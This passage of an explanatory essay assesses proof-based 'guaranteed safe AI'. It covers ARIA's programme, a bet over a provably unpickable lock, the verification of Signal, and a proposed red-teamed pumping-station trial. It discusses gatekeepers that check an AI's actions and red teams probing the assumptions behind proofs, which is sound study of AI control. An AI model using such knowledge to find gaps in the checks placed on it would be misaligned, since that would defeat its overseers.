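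Some critics don't regard better software security as a plan for AI safety. One reply is that a safe AI is of limited use if somebody can steal a copy and use it for something else, and that the leading companies couldn't currently stop a determined government from stealing one. Verified software could help protect a model's weights, because they are a file on a computer, but it could do less to protect the ideas behind the model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give some of those ideas away.

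### What the programme has produced

ARIA has highlighted one project from its original physical applications, SAILS, which is about the supply of medicines and is led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes they described, and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. It is now working with companies to build and test some of these.

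This is useful preparation, particularly because people who write models of an industry often know too little about it. But ARIA has reported no trial in which an AI ran part of a supply chain behind a gatekeeper. A proof about a model of deliveries would also no longer apply if a factory fire, for example, made a delivery slower than the model allows. ARIA said its other early application projects would run to their planned end and that it was considering extending a few of them.

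Most of the programme's effort now goes into an open-source toolkit. One planned component is a database that accepts a new entry only with a proof that it meets the stated conditions. Many AI agents could then work on one large proof at the same time without rechecking the whole database for each new entry. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will also use the toolkit to train their models, since a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests. If that works, the better models will make the toolkit more useful, but the toolkit will also have helped make frontier AI more capable.

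Another part of the plan is to prove that a system settles down. Suppose that at each step a controller moves a tank's level halfway towards 5. Starting from 9, the level goes to 7, then 6, then 5.5, so its distance from 5 goes from 4 to 2 to 1 to 0.5. A proof that this distance always halves shows that the level will approach 5 from any starting point, so there is no need to follow every path it could take. A quantity that always falls like this is called a Lyapunov function. For a power grid controlled by a neural network, nobody could write such a function by hand, so Ammann wants to train a second neural network to represent one and then have a small checker confirm that its value always falls.

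The checker has to prove a property of a neural network for every state of the grid, and existing tools perform worse as networks get larger and have more inputs. The small controllers in the 2026 verification competition had two to six variables, while a national grid has thousands. Ammann says that such certificates take far less computation to check than to find. Even if that is true, checking them may still take too much.

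The cybersecurity projects have barely started. One of them, Keystone, involves researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL, a Swiss university, who want to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. If a hospital and a law firm use the same graphics chip, for example, a proof could show that neither can receive the other's data. It would not show whether the model gives the hospital good advice.

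By 3 December 2026, Ammann's programme had still not announced the full list of winners from its first cybersecurity call. It had opened a second, under which teams will build and verify software in eight-week cycles and a central "red team" will attack each verified system. If the red team may attack whatever it likes, its successes will show which assumptions the provers failed to list. Provers who tested their own work would probably overlook the same assumptions again.

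### A bet about a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects included a mechanical lock that was provably impossible to pick. Hatfield-Dodds called this a great proposal and "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro said he wasn't into betting. He said he was claiming that such projects should happen, not that they would, and that he didn't see any huge barriers to them. Goldhaber accepted the bet instead, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

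They agreed on these terms, in the discussion that followed the proposal by Omohundro and Tegmark:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, the proof shows that nobody can pick it mechanically, and at least three matching copies exist.
- If such a lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one of them succeeds.
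- If it isn't clear whether anyone made the locks, or nobody makes a credible attempt to pick one, each of them gives half his stake to charity.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it beforehand.
- Raemon, a member of the team that runs the website LessWrong, settles any dispute. He said that in practice he would probably go with the majority view of his colleagues.

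Goldhaber asked why one lock wasn't enough. Hatfield-Dodds answered that a lock people could make only once wouldn't be useful in practice, and that someone might bend a part a few hours into a public contest.

Suppose an ordinary lock has five pins, and the key must lift each one to the right height out of ten. There are 100,000 possible keys, but a skilled picker can push the pins one at a time and feel when each is in place, so 50 tries are enough. A timing attack on a password works the same way. Omohundro proposes separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that decides whether it is right, so that a picker learns nothing about the correct key from the part he can touch.

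A proof that such a lock cannot be picked would need a definition of picking. Participants in the discussion asked whether the definition should include a key-shaped electronic device that measures pressure and adjusts itself, or a robot arm that takes the real key out of its owner's pocket. It is also unclear whether trying every key should count. If only a thousand keys were possible, someone trying one a minute would open the lock in less than 17 hours. One participant thought that finding a good definition was a large part of the difficulty, and that an independent person should judge the definition after the proof was finished.

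The bet is a fair test of several objections at once. The lock is small, and almost everyone agrees roughly what it should do. But its maker still has to specify what counts as an attack, model metal parts that wear and bend, and manufacture copies that match the design closely enough for the proof to apply. Experts who have the plans then look for whatever the proof left out. If a verified lock survived that, it would be hard to argue that proofs about physical objects are worthless.

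A successful lock wouldn't show that proofs can make AI safe, because a lock contains no AI and interacts with very little of the world. And if Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried to build one, the result will reflect what people chose to work on more than what is possible. He had offered to discuss making the bet conditional on a registered attempt, which would have helped to distinguish a lack of effort from impossibility, but the final terms don't include this condition.

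Goldhaber later put his chance of winning below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one project combining physical and computer security to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he wasn't sure how much AI alone might speed things up. Ignoring the outcomes in which the money goes to charity, a bet of $1,000 to win $10,000 breaks even at a one in 11 chance of winning, or about 9 per cent. So by then the bet was roughly fair at best by his own estimate. As of July 2026, the page on which they made the bet recorded no resolution, and the first deadline was five months away.

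### The messaging app and other demonstrations

In the talk published in November 2025, Tegmark said that his group and the Beneficial AI Foundation were still verifying Signal and building tools that let many people work on one proof. The tools resemble Blueprint, which mathematicians use to divide a long proof into small statements and track which ones are finished.

Signal is a better demonstration than another set of short exercises, because it is already in use and attackers have good reasons to target it. The significance of the result will depend on which parts the proof covers. A proof about the encryption could show that someone who intercepts a message learns nothing useful from it. It couldn't protect a user who left her phone unlocked on a train, and it would protect her from spyware only if it also covered the phone's operating system.

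Other people have tried to verify everything from the program down to the chip. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one such project, in which many AI agents did the work under machine-checked proofs, and records its costs and errors. It concludes mainly that verification is now worth the expense, because people can't use AI-written work on this scale unless a proof checker has checked it. That is plausible, since nobody can read code as fast as AI can write it, but the judgement comes from someone who built the system. The verified kernel xv6 and the JavaScript engine SafeJIT are stronger evidence that AI has made proofs cheaper to produce, though neither includes a model of anything outside the computer.

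### The charge of vaporware

In early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware", a word for products that companies announce but never deliver. He said he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet, but didn't find papers and posts compelling, however detailed.

A supporter replied that this criticism was unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and no researcher he knew of had promised a major project by then. He said several thought it better to clarify the concepts first and wait for AI to make the systems easier to build. He agreed there was no compelling demonstration yet, but said the projects funded by ARIA and others should serve as tests.

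For software, waiting turned out to be reasonable. AI has made proofs so much easier to produce that a team that started by hand in 2024 might have finished later than one that waited. The objection that the proposal is vaporware no longer applies to its software part.

Some of the tests that a supporter of proof-based safety was counting on in 2025 are gone. ARIA cancelled the second round of physical applications, and its plans for energy and transport now depend on tools still under development. Goldhaber and Omohundro had imagined that groups would fine-tune a model called Llama 4 in 2025 to write verified software and hardware, and that the world's software vulnerabilities would then rapidly disappear. They offered this as a hopeful scenario, not a forecast, and the vulnerabilities remain. One participant in the discussion estimated that most of their list would take at least five to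 ten years and an effort like the Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI to help. Omohundro replied that AI would do most of the work. The participant agreed, but worried about persuading programmers to change their habits and about replacing old physical equipment.

A small demonstration could be convincing. ARIA could put an AI in charge of one pumping station for a year, with a gatekeeper on the pumps and a red team trying to cause a flood. The project team would need to publish its model and specification in advance, count the safe actions the gatekeeper refused, and report every time the water did something impossible under the model. Engineers have already verified controllers for simpler plants, so the new parts would be the powerful AI and the attackers.
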